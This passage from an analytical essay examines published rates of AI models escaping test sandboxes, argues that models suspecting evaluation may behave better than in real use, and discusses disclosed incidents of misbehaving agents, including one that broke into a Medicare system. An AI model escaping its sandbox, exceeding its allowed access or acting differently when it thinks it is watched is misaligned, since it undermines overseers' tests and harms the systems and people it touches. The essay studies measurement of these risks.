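The figures don't show that capability caused the improvement. The rate fell about twelvefold between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, then barely changed for Mythos 5.2, which was another clear advance in capability. If greater capability had caused the first fall, the rate should probably have fallen again. A change in training is a more natural explanation, and Anthropic had reason to make one. In August 2026 it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. To measure the effect of training, a developer could train two copies of one model, only one of them with the training against escapes, and give both the same test.

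A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. That figure comes from a different test and doesn't apply to the sandbox scenarios.

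Still, such suspicion could make the measured rate much lower than the rate in real work. If a model suspected a test in 90 per cent of scenarios and never left the sandbox in those, but left it in 31 per cent of the rest, its overall rate would be 0.1 × 31 = 3.1 per cent, which is the published figure. In real work, if it never suspected a test there, its rate would be 31 per cent, ten times as high.

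There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. Suspecting a test could also have the opposite effect, because a model that thinks it is in a harmless exercise may break out more readily than it would on a real company's computers. Researchers can look for the effect by suppressing the model's awareness of tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering its internal activity, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave. In their own eight settings, models very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test, but a model can notice a test without writing that down.

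Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Pan and colleagues' simulations give a small example of such sudden changes. A steady rate across two or three models is therefore weak evidence that a much larger model will show the same rate.

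### Rates and totals

An agent that backfires less often per action can still cause more harm if people give it more or longer tasks. Suppose an older agent takes 20 actions on a typical task and one action in 1,000 backfires, for an average of 0.02 backfires per task. A newer agent backfires only once in 10,000 actions, so its owner gives it tasks that take 2,000 actions. It averages 0.2 backfires per task, ten times as many as the older agent.

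The same calculation applies to the sandbox figures. The escape rate for Mythos 5.2 is about one-thirteenth of the rate for Mythos 5, so if companies ran the newer model thirteen times as often in similarly weak sandboxes, they could expect roughly as many escapes as before. The damage would depend on what lay outside the sandbox, and a company is likely to keep more valuable things within reach of an agent it trusts.

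Published incidents usually come without a rate, and rates measured in tests don't show how many actions AI systems take in real use. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, 2026) reports on OpenAI's disclosures, which covered 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. These are separate from the 19 cases the UK AI Security Institute found in its hacking tests. OpenAI searched billions of runs in the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. If there had been 19 cases in one billion runs, the rate would be about one in 53 million.

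That figure would be misleading, because the 19 cases are only those that OpenAI both found and published. A tiny rate also doesn't mean the harm is small, since a single run was enough to break into a government system.

Most of the 19 cases date from May or June. OpenAI's agents may have become safer after that, but the company may also have searched those months more thoroughly or not yet found the later cases. The Medicare breach came to light only months later, so a low count for September could still rise by December. To show whether its agents are improving, OpenAI would have to publish how many actions they took each month, how many of those it checked, and how many backfires it found.
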